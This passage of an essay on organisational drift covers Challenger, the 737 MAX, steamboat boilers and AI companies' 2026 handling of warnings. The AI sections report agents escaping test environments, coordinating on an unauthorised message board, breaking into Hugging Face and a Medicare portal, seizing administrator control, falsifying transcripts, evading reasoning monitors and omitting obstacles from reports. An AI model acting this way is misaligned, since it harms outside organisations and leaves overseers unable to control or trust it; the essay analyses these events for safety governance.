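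In 1985 Thiokol also tested how well the rings sprang back after being squeezed. At 38°C a ring kept contact with the metal. At 10°C it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

A launch constraint was supposed to hold until someone had solved the problem or shown that it wouldn't happen on the next flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, treated it as a subject to discuss at each review. He waived it six times in a row before *Challenger*, and the senior officials in charge of the shuttle programme knew nothing about the constraint or the waivers. NASA's system for tracking anomalies from flight to flight didn't alert them either. Arnold Aldrich, the programme's manager, told the Rogers Commission that the booster project no longer counted O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody logged it.

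### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers heard that the temperature at the launch site might fall to −8°C overnight. That evening they advised NASA not to launch unless the rings were at least 12°C, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior official at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the advice but wouldn't launch against it. Somebody pointed out that hot gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 24°C. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly couldn't put numbers on his concern when NASA asked him to.

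Thiokol's staff then left the call to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting until they realised that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision to withdraw Thiokol's objection. Contractors normally had to prove to NASA that they were ready, but Lund later testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready."

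The next morning, a booster joint failed and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts. The launch director, Gene Thomas, and the programme's top officials testified that nobody had told them about Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known. He said this with hindsight, but the Commission also thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

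The institution failed, but the technical argument also had a gap. The Commission's report lists the temperature and the damage for every flight. Of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA recovered, four launched with the joints between booster segments colder than 18°C, and all four showed erosion or heat marks at those joints. Only three of the 19 warmer flights did. During the telephone call, people compared one damaged cold flight with one damaged warm flight, which made temperature look unimportant. Counting the undamaged flights as well would have answered the demand for numbers much better.

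This makes *Challenger* an imperfect example of an organisation ignoring what it understood. The engineers understood enough to be afraid, but they could not prove the danger, which they had to do to win the argument. Better research could have helped them, but it could not have given them certainty, because the joints were at about −1°C at launch, far colder than on any previous flight. The decision would still have depended on who had the burden of proof.

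People also disagree about whether the managers weighed the risk against commercial interests or had gradually come to underestimate it. The Commission concluded that Thiokol reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer", which suggests that they weighed the two. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says that discussion of the accident has been dominated by the Commission's account, in which managers knew or should have known of the hazard and communicated it badly. But a manager who put the risk of losing the shuttle at even a few per cent would have had strong selfish reasons to wait a day for warmer weather. Managers who launched for commercial reasons must therefore have thought the risk was very small. Both explanations can be true if the managers had come to underestimate the risk over several years and then weighed that low estimate against commercial interests.

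### Boeing and its regulator

Boeing developed the 737 MAX for commercial reasons. When its competitor Airbus announced a more efficient airliner, Boeing could either design a new aircraft or put larger engines on the existing 737. Modifying the 737 was quicker and cheaper, according to Barkett and colleagues. If the regulator accepted the modified plane as a version of the same aircraft, airlines would also avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots.

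The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. At first it was a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing gave it more authority over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor measuring the angle of the nose to the oncoming air. Each change passed its own assessment, but together they meant that one faulty sensor could make the software push the nose down repeatedly.

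Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, an article about what AI developers can learn from disasters, add that Boeing cited the system's good record in a military tanker as evidence that it was safe. But the MAX version differed in important ways, so the tanker's record gave false assurance, and pilots were not told about the differences.

America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have caught the problem, but under its system of delegated certification, Boeing employees acting as the FAA's authorised representatives did much of the safety analysis. Delegation uses the engineers who know the aircraft best. It also means that the people checking the work depend on the company for their salaries. A Congressional investigation found that when some FAA engineers raised concerns about the certification, their managers overruled them.

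MCAS brought down a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. The 737 MAX kept flying between the two crashes. China's regulator grounded it the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. The fleet stayed grounded for well over a year.

Preventing these crashes required no scientific discovery, because engineers already knew that sensors fail and that a critical system shouldn't depend on a single sensor. The missing knowledge was how the parts behaved together, which a better analysis of the whole aircraft might have shown. But Boeing would have had to want that analysis, or the FAA would have had to demand it. Boeing had strong reasons not to want it, because a major finding could have delayed the aircraft or led the FAA to require new training.

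### Why flying is still safe

The 737 MAX crashes stand out partly because airliner crashes are now rare. Flying is many times safer than it was fifty years ago, even though aircraft have become more complicated and airlines compete fiercely. This improvement is strong evidence that technical knowledge and commercial pressure can coexist with safety.

Engineers contributed much of the improvement in aviation safety by building more reliable aircraft and installing flight recorders, which let investigators reconstruct a crash. But the industry also has institutions that collect information about accidents and mistakes and act on it. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American accidents independently of the FAA and the manufacturers, and publishes its findings in full. The Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts anonymous reports without assigning blame, so a pilot who nearly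 lands on the wrong runway can describe the mistake without fear of punishment. A confusing sign can then be fixed before it causes a crash.

Reports of near misses counter false assurance. A company that counts only disasters keeps recording none and becomes complacent. If it also counts near misses, it may notice that they are becoming more frequent.

Kroll and colleagues describe research on "high-reliability organisations", which operate dangerous technology with unusually few accidents. Staff at these organisations treat small irregularities as information, value maintenance as much as innovation, and use independent cross-checks. Junior crew members can overrule senior ones when safety requires it. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which checks the work that keeps submarine hulls watertight, shows how important it is to keep these habits under pressure. According to Kroll and colleagues,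 the only submarine under the programme lost in an accident was the USS *Scorpion*. The Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable, even in well-run organisations, when the parts of a system interact in complicated ways and affect one another quickly. He also argued that extra safeguards can make such systems harder to understand. Kroll and colleagues side with the engineer Nancy Leveson, who thinks added controls help if designers derive them from a model of the whole system. She prefers to remove the hazard by redesigning the system, as Boeing could have done by not letting a single sensor control so much.

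Aviation also has advantages that AI may lack. A crash kills the airline's own customers and frightens away others, so much of the harm falls on the industry. An AI company whose product mainly harms people other than its customers has much less incentive to learn from accidents. Aviation accidents are also visible, investigators can usually find the cause, and society survives each one, so the industry could improve its rules over a long series of them.

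### What new evidence can change

Researchers can influence a firm that weighs fines against the cost of compliance by making violations easier to detect. Suppose a firm can save $30 million by skipping a required test, and the fine for skipping it is $200 million. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is $20 million, so skipping the test saves money. If researchers develop a check that outsiders can run, and this raises the chance to 50%, the expected fine rises to $100 million and skipping the test no longer saves money. If the law sets no fine, the research doesn't change the firm's calculation.

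In a drifting firm, by contrast, managers don't think they are breaking a rule, so a larger fine may not worry them. More evidence may not help either, because they can treat it as one more example of a problem they have already accepted. NASA and Thiokol kept learning about the O-rings for eight years and mostly responded by raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

Kroll and colleagues recount that Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would threaten the bank's bonds. The bank responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The test had identified the risk, but the bank was free to change the model instead of its investments.

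Findings are harder to set aside if an organisation decides in advance what it will do about them. Thomas, the launch director, told the Commission that a 12°C limit should have been in the document that controlled launch decisions. Researchers could have supplied that number months earlier, without the pressure of a pending launch. But a written limit isn't enough, because the launch constraint was also a written rule and Mulloy could waive it. The power to grant exceptions has to belong to someone who isn't responsible for the schedule.

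The technology industry already does something like this to keep its websites running, through a practice called site reliability engineering. A company might promise that a service will work 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Once engineers have used up this "error budget", they stop launching new features until the service is stable again. Kroll and colleagues note that executives can usually override the rule, though company culture deliberately discourages it, and that companies adopt the practice because reliability serves their long-term business interests. When safety conflicts with those interests, they expect that regulation or some other outside force will have to constrain the company.

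Internal critics need similar backing. Many organisations appoint someone to argue against a plan, but Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent wasn't sincere or colleagues saw it as a formality. Boisjoly was sincere, well informed and free to speak, but he was still overruled because other people had the authority to decide.

### Are AI companies drifting?

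Barkett and colleagues think all four mechanisms are present at frontier developers. The companies race one another, and each release that causes no visible disaster makes the next easier to justify. Safety researchers and executives work in different parts of the organisation. The developers also write their own safety frameworks, run many of the tests and decide whether they have passed, which Barkett and colleagues compare to Boeing's self-certification. The comparison is reasonable, although Boeing at least worked under a regulator with detailed standards and decades of experience.

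Kroll and colleagues see the same hazards in AI and criticise technical safety research more sharply. They argue that alignment, benchmarks and red-teaming deal with components, whereas safety depends on the whole system of people, incentives and machines. They also ask what use a voluntary test is if leaders routinely release products that fail it. Their objection is strong against a company that presents good test scores as proof of safety, but weaker against technical research as a whole, because a company or regulator analysing the whole system would still need to know how the model behaves.

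They also reject the idea that AI is too novel for traditional safety science. Much of that science seems to apply, since a hurried executive can ignore a warning about any technology. But some AI models, unlike an O-ring, recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Barkett and colleagues therefore treat interpretability as a prerequisite for safety, arguing that people who can't see what a system is doing will improvise and get used to improvising. They want developers to release models in stages, require positive evidence of safety at each stage, and keep the power to halt separate from the power to ship.

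Existing methods could probably have prevented some recent AI incidents, which suggests that AI developers sometimes fail to use what they know, as Boeing did. Outsiders can rarely tell why, because few AI companies undergo audits of how they handle warnings.

The historical cases can't settle whether AI companies are drifting. Barkett and colleagues chose disasters with unusually thorough records, and they acknowledge that these cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. If nearly all organisations work under heavy production pressure, an investigator who studies only disasters will find pressure almost every time, even if it rarely leads to disaster. Casper's argument that disasters seldom come from people who follow best practice has the same weakness. Hindsight also makes the one warning that mattered stand out from hundreds that didn't. Barkett and colleagues cite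 a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalised deviance in every industry examined, but this shows that drift is common, not that it usually kills people. Studies of high-reliability organisations have the opposite bias if researchers pick the organisations for their success.

Unlike NASA in the 1980s, AI companies also employ many people who study these dangers and talk about them constantly. Barkett and colleagues concede this but argue that awareness doesn't prevent drift if the incentives and reporting lines stay the same. They admit that this claim is hard to verify.

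Still, they propose a way to check. Developers publish successive versions of their safety frameworks, and researchers could compare the dates and contents of the changes with other events. If a company is learning, its rules should change after new test results or incidents, and its thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If it is drifting, its rules should loosen after competitors' launches. The check isn't perfect, because a company can respond to a rival and cite new safety evidence at the same time. But outsiders can do it before a disaster, using public documents.

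## What did AI companies do with warnings in 2026?

AI companies received many technical warnings about their own systems in 2026, and public dates show how long several of them took to act. Some warnings came from monitoring software and others from pre-release tests. Nobody noticed some breaches until someone checked months later.

| Signal | Who received it | Time until action | What the company did |
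|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI | About 40 days | Took the affected system offline on 5 July, after it had failed |
| 27 June: alert about suspicious activity in the research network | OpenAI's on-call staff | 8 days | Investigated but let the test continue, until the same shutdown on 5 July |
| 5 July: evidence that agents had taken control of a shared system | OpenAI's incident responders | Same day | Shut the system down, fixed some weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
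| 19 July: another alert | OpenAI's security staff | 1 day | Stopped the test, then ended all use of the main model by 25 July |
| From April: Anthropic's models breaking into outside organisations during tests | Anthropic, when it looked back in July | Three to four months | Disclosed the breaches on 30 July and paused some tests and training |
| 18 June: access to an Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI, in August | 12 weeks | Told the Australian government on 10 September |
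| Early August: signs that the Astra model might have "Critical" hacking ability | OpenAI | Before release | Restricted internal use and delayed the release |
| 20 September: an agent in training reached an outside chatbot | OpenAI | 5 days or less | Stopped that training run, then paused training of its most capable models |
| September: GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its instructions | OpenAI | Before release | Shelved the model |

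### An alert that did not stop the test

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private collections of code. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability, so it had switched off some of the safeguards it puts on its public models. Most of the activity came from a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

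Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimated that 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them had joined the attack.

OpenAI had received a warning two weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI confirmed this in its August 2026 technical report. Its responders had traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board and moving through the network, but the on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". METR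 and Redwood didn't set out to check this account because their terms excluded OpenAI's own investigation process.

In late May, another OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity made a shared system unavailable, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the system offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about the weakness. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

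OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or understand why it mattered, when they dealt with the outage. Its responders had found the board more than a week earlier. Barkett and colleagues call this structural secrecy, because the information got lost without anyone needing to hide it.

Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have been enough to prevent the break-in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to runs that began on or after 7 July, and they built a new message board after OpenAI removed the first. A halt would have helped only if it had lasted until somebody understood why the agents were cooperating. The restart on 7 July therefore looks like the more serious mistake, because by then OpenAI knew agents had taken over one of its systems.

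OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week after it ended. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had hacked it, OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Three days later, another alert led OpenAI's staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials. They asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that it had already done so while investigating the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

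The company then moved quickly. It stopped the test on 20 July, told the public the next day, and had ended all training and use of the prototype by 25 July. Monitoring software had raised alerts in both June and July, but by the second alert an outside victim had already gone public, and the evidence soon pointed to OpenAI.

### Who has to prove what

OpenAI's automated monitors now read the agents' written reasoning and actions, and page staff at any hour about the most serious cases. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity.

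The new rule reverses the burden of proof, because a run now stops unless somebody shows that the alarm is false. In June the run continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous, much as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that *Challenger* would fail. The rule still depends on staff following it, and in August OpenAI had not yet settled exactly who would decide whether to pause or restart work.

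False alarms could gradually lead staff to stop following the rule. Suppose the monitors page staff 80 times a month and only one alert is real. Staff who assume that an alert is false will be right 79 times out of 80, so they will be tempted to dismiss alerts without investigating. If better monitoring cut the alerts to five and still caught the real one, staff would have much more reason to take each one seriously. So technical research can affect whether an organisation follows its own rule, even though it can't write or enforce the rule.

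OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI made it after improving its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the estimate doesn't show how they would handle behaviour nobody has seen before. Agents' transcripts may also become less reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts METR and Redwood evaluated, agents had falsified small parts because they wrongly believed that the test's scoring system would check how they had found their answers.

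### Breaches that came to light later

Anthropic did not notice when several of its models broke into companies from test environments it thought were sealed. According to the Center for AI Safety, which publishes a newsletter on AI risk, Anthropic discovered the breaches when it investigated its models after the attack on Hugging Face. On 30 July, it disclosed that the models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Meta then found similar breaches by its own models.

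After Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the fault publicly, their rivals looked for the same fault and found it. Every developer learned from the published failure that the danger was real, which is how supporters of technical research expect evidence to work. But Anthropic could have looked months earlier. At the end of August, it announced that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

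The Medicare case involved a delay in detecting the incident and another in reporting it. An OpenAI agent reportedly gained access to the Australian portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay. The second lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out, and was mostly due to the time OpenAI took to decide to report what it knew. Monitoring software can't make a company report an incident, but a law could require it to do so by a deadline.

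### Tests that stopped a release

OpenAI also held back work when its tests gave bad results. On 7 August it announced that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be the first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. It paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security standards. Later that month it announced a two-week pause in training models for deployment, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September, about four weeks after the 7 August announcement.

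OpenAI paused training again in September, this time for its most capable systems. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had contacted an outside chatbot during training on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

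Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported on 29 September that OpenAI had withdrawn the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. These are measures of alignment, and OpenAI held the model back because of them while competing hard with Anthropic for business customers. The decision is evidence against the view that technical findings never restrain a company.

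The case is weaker evidence about recklessness, though. An agent that exceeds its instructions and reports its work badly also annoys paying customers, so OpenAI had a selfish reason to delay GPT-6.1. A harder test would be a model that pleased customers and endangered only strangers, because the company would bear little of the harm. The delay of Astra in August comes closer to that test, since a model that is very good at hacking can hurt people who never bought it. But OpenAI's agents had broken into another company a month earlier, so OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to worry about its reputation.

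### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after shelving its predecessor. The same day it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the new model's safety tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the card's findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning.

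OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported its own work. It then released GPT-6.2, which did worse on a closely related measure than GPT-6, the model already on sale. GPT-6.2 may still be a great improvement on GPT-6.1, since this comparison is with GPT-6. But it is unclear what standard OpenAI applied. If the standard was roughly "no worse overall than what customers already have", each release can inherit the faults of the last, even as the models become more capable.

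Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint. He thinks equal scores on alignment tests mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and alignment to get harder. He also credits the company for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI reports that it increased monitoring and applied its strongest safeguards yet.

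The findings on monitoring matter most for OpenAI's reforms. After July the company made reading its models' reasoning one of its main protections, but by November it was selling a model that could sometimes evade this protection more easily than the previous model could. A monitor that also checks actions can still catch a good deal, as Mowshowitz accepts, but a test result can stop a release only while the test still detects the problem.

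### A pledge that depends on the competition

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained an unconditional pledge to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped that pledge in the version in force since February 2026, and no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over competitors. It argued that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. A natural criticism is that the pledge was supposed to withstand competition, so the new policy removes the commitment in the situation where it was most needed.

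In the two-company game described earlier, Anthropic is right if the competitor will proceed regardless, because waiting then prevents nothing. But when both companies think the danger is high, each would rather wait if it trusts the other to do the same. An unconditional pledge could then persuade a competitor to hold back, whereas a conditional one leaves it unsure what the other company will do.

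Anthropic's old pledge could help only if rivals were frightened enough to want an agreement and confident enough that Anthropic would keep its word. Rivals who thought the danger was low would proceed even if they were certain that Anthropic would wait. Few rivals seemed frightened enough in February. By September, after the break-ins, the leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly calling for a slower pace, which makes a firm commitment look more useful than it did when Anthropic gave it up.

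Anthropic paused some work in August even though the old pledge no longer bound it. In November a spokesperson said that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Competitors and the public know that a company can be sincere about this and still change its mind under pressure.

### Warnings from staff

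Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profits before safety.

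These sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the number of sources doesn't show how common the worry is. Their accounts are still some evidence that AI companies employ people who understand the danger. As at Thiokol, the question is whether those people can affect decisions.

The companies are discussing whether to keep their most powerful models for internal use. That would protect the public from customers who misuse them, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came mainly from a model that OpenAI never planned to sell. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not cover the danger from internal models.

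Five people told Reuters that OpenAI employees had also been warning top leaders and the board about the company's security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 (NDTV, *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*). Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, wrote that with competition so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in security and responds decisively to risks. In August it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

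Most of these warnings were about outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology, not about agents getting out. They are evidence of the company's general priorities, but they can't explain why the on-call staff let a particular test continue in June.

In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers involved in the Hugging Face investigation. The company accused them of breaking its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the three responded in a public letter. Outsiders can't judge the accusation without the evidence. But even a justified dismissal may make colleagues more hesitant to raise concerns if they don't know what the rules allow. Aviation's anonymous reporting system exists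 partly to remove the fear of speaking up.

### Weak science, poor security or competition

The year's failures have three plausible explanations. Researchers may not have known enough to predict or control the agents. Companies may have neglected ordinary security. Or competition may have led companies to override warnings they understood.

The July incident partly supports the first explanation. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, which may have reinforced the habit. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reported the company's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security. The investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI described the agents as looking online for solutions to the test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents had found a way to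 produce the answers within hours, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring system worked. Hiding the answers better would help if OpenAI is right, but would do little if METR and Redwood are.

The evidence for poor security is stronger. Within two days of the July outage, OpenAI had stopped giving new research runs the shared password that many of them had used, so this fix didn't need a scientific breakthrough. On 19 July, agents took control of a machine through a flaw that was already public, and Axios reported that they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI had also focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on its staff's coding tools and watched research tests less closely. It later found that a reviewing system it already offered to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it examined.

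OpenAI had a legitimate reason to test the agents without their usual safeguards, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But that reason doesn't justify testing without monitoring, because a monitor that only watches the agents and alerts a person when something goes wrong doesn't change their abilities.

Competition could explain why security was poor in the first place, since careful security takes time, but the evidence is mostly staff testimony about general priorities. The pauses and the shelved release show that competition didn't always determine what companies did. Similar failures also seem to occur without it. The Center for AI Safety reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found agents taking unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during hacking tests. If the institute ran those tests itself, such failures can happen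 without a commercial race, as the Soviet anthrax leak did.

Critics often combine the explanations. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that the ability to understand and control models has not kept up with their power, and that chief executives with enormous financial conflicts of interest decide what to release. Both claims can be true, and each problem makes the other worse, since uncertain results are easier to dismiss.

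Poor security seems to be the best-supported explanation for why the agents in the Hugging Face incident got out and why nobody stopped them in time. Weak science better explains why they tried to get out. Competition may have contributed to both problems, but outsiders have seen little direct evidence that it influenced the decisions made in June and July. The September escape makes it less likely that poor security is the whole explanation, because it happened after OpenAI had announced its reforms, though the company may not have finished implementing them.

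### What would settle it

The most useful missing fact is why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. If they had no authority to stop it, or no written rule for when to stop it, the organisation's practice was at fault. If somebody told them that stopping would put a deadline at too much risk, competition or production pressure is the better explanation. If they had the authority and looked at the evidence carefully, but nobody at the time could have recognised the danger, the science was too weak.

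Hindsight makes that last possibility hard to judge. To get around this, researchers could show the June alert, mixed in with alerts that came to nothing, to experienced security staff at other organisations who don't know which incident it belongs to. If most of them would have stopped the run, OpenAI's staff missed something that competent staff would normally have caught. If hardly any would have, it makes little sense to blame OpenAI's staff.

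OpenAI's records from before the incident would help as well. If somebody proposed monitoring the research tests earlier, the reply would show whether managers thought it was technically impossible, never got round to it, or refused because it would slow the work. A team saw the message board in May, and it would also matter whom they told.

METR wants independent researchers to investigate such incidents. The Decoder, a news site, lists the questions it thinks they should answer, including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. The answers would mainly show whether the science was too weak. To find out whether managers overrode a warning, investigators would also need internal messages and release schedules, and the power to demand them. METR had no such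 power at OpenAI, where it worked by invitation. It acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its choices in drafting the report, but it stands by its conclusions. State prosecutors have begun to demand documents from OpenAI and may find it easier to learn who knew what in June.

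## Has scientific understanding brought regulation in other fields?

Lawmakers can force a company to act on a danger it would rather ignore, and supporters of technical research expect good evidence to help them do so. In other fields, research preceded fairly effective rules on steamboat boilers, ozone-destroying chemicals and open-air nuclear tests. Companies paid for research that prolonged doubt about the harms of leaded petrol and cigarettes, and governments took far longer to regulate them.

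### Experiments on exploding boilers

James Watt built low-pressure steam engines and campaigned against high-pressure ones because he expected their boilers to explode. *High-pressure steam engines and computer software* (Leveson, 1992; reprinted in *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021) recounts that his campaign had little effect. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, and steamboat owners bought them. America's Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

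Engineers added safety valves, as well as lead plugs meant to melt when a boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. Leveson gives two reasons. Engineers didn't understand what happened inside a boiler, and they designed for careful operators even though many crews had little training and could get more work done by overriding the safety devices.

In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed perhaps sixty people at Memphis. The Treasury Secretary then agreed to pay about $1,500 for experiments by the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for practical science. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls this the first federal money for private research.

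The researchers tested the popular theories one at a time. A respected engineer believed that water added to an overheated boiler turned instantly into steam and burst it. When the researchers tried this, the pressure fell. Steamboat men in the West thought that only a sudden rise in pressure caused explosions, so the researchers took a boiler to a quarry and blew it up by raising the pressure gradually. They also found that steam could squeeze some of the metal out of the alloys in safety plugs, making the plugs less reliable, and solved this by enclosing the alloy in a tube.

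The Institute sent its reports to Congress in 1836 and 1837. It recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for owners who broke the rules. A Senate committee considered the findings, according to *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*, but the House refused to act until the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838. *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) puts the death toll at 81, while *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) puts it at 151. White argues that Congress passed the first steamboat safety law that summer because people feared sudden, random death, and that Americans' general view of regulation had hardly changed.

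The Act of 1838 was weak. Local judges appointed the inspectors, boat owners paid them $5 per inspection, and the law didn't say what a boiler had to do to pass. Congress also made an explosion count as evidence of negligence, which should have helped victims in court, but few sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

In 1852 the U.S. Congress replaced this with a law that no passenger steamer could get its papers until it met the law's safety requirements. Government inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers. Every boat had to carry a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew couldn't tamper with it.

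### Did the research make the boats safer?

Langlois and colleagues combined records of explosions with estimates of how far people travelled on the western rivers, where most of the explosions happened. Averaging their yearly figures gives these rates:

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1837 | 35 | 272 |
| 1839–1852 | 9 | 88 |
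| 1853–1860 | 2 | 28 |

The death rate fell by about two-thirds after both the weak Act of 1838 and the strong Act of 1852, but steamboats had been getting safer all along. After allowing for this trend, Langlois and colleagues found no effect from the first Act and a clear effect from the second. If the earlier trend had continued, there would have been about 2.7 times as many explosions per mile between 1853 and 1860. Some of that difference may be due to better pumps and gauges, which were also spreading around 1850, rather than to the inspectors.

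The public had a different impression of the years before 1852. A letter writer in Scientific American recalled that disasters had been "constantly on the increase" until Congress acted. The writer was right in that explosions on the western rivers rose from about 12 in 1836 to 17 in 1848, but people travelled more than three times as far in 1848, so the risk per mile had more than halved. Voters respond to the number of disasters they hear about, so they can become more afraid of a growing industry even as it becomes safer.

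The historian John Burke described these events in 1966 as the gradual victory of informed regulation over a failed free market. Langlois and colleagues dispute this, suggesting that the government may have done more for safety by paying for research and publishing it than by making rules. However, they didn't measure the effect of the research separately. The findings also spread slowly. The Institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies, and few steamboat men knew about it until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents reprinted long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

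A better reason to doubt that the experiments produced the effective law is that lawmakers could have adopted two of the most useful precautions without them. In 1817, a committee in Philadelphia that didn't know why boilers exploded had already recommended that boilers be tested and that each boat carry a locked safety valve. The state legislature ignored its advice, and 35 years passed before Congress required both. The experiments did discredit several false theories and make the case for inspection more respectable.

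The history of boilers on land supports this doubt. Congress left factory boilers and locomotives out of the law, although the same science applied to them. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain. Leveson attributes the lower British figure to the enforcement of high standards. That enforcement need not have come from state inspectors, since insurers and private associations did much of the inspection in Britain. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) describes how repeated inquiries into factory boilers failed to produce a system of official inspection.

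### Why DuPont gave up its chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light.

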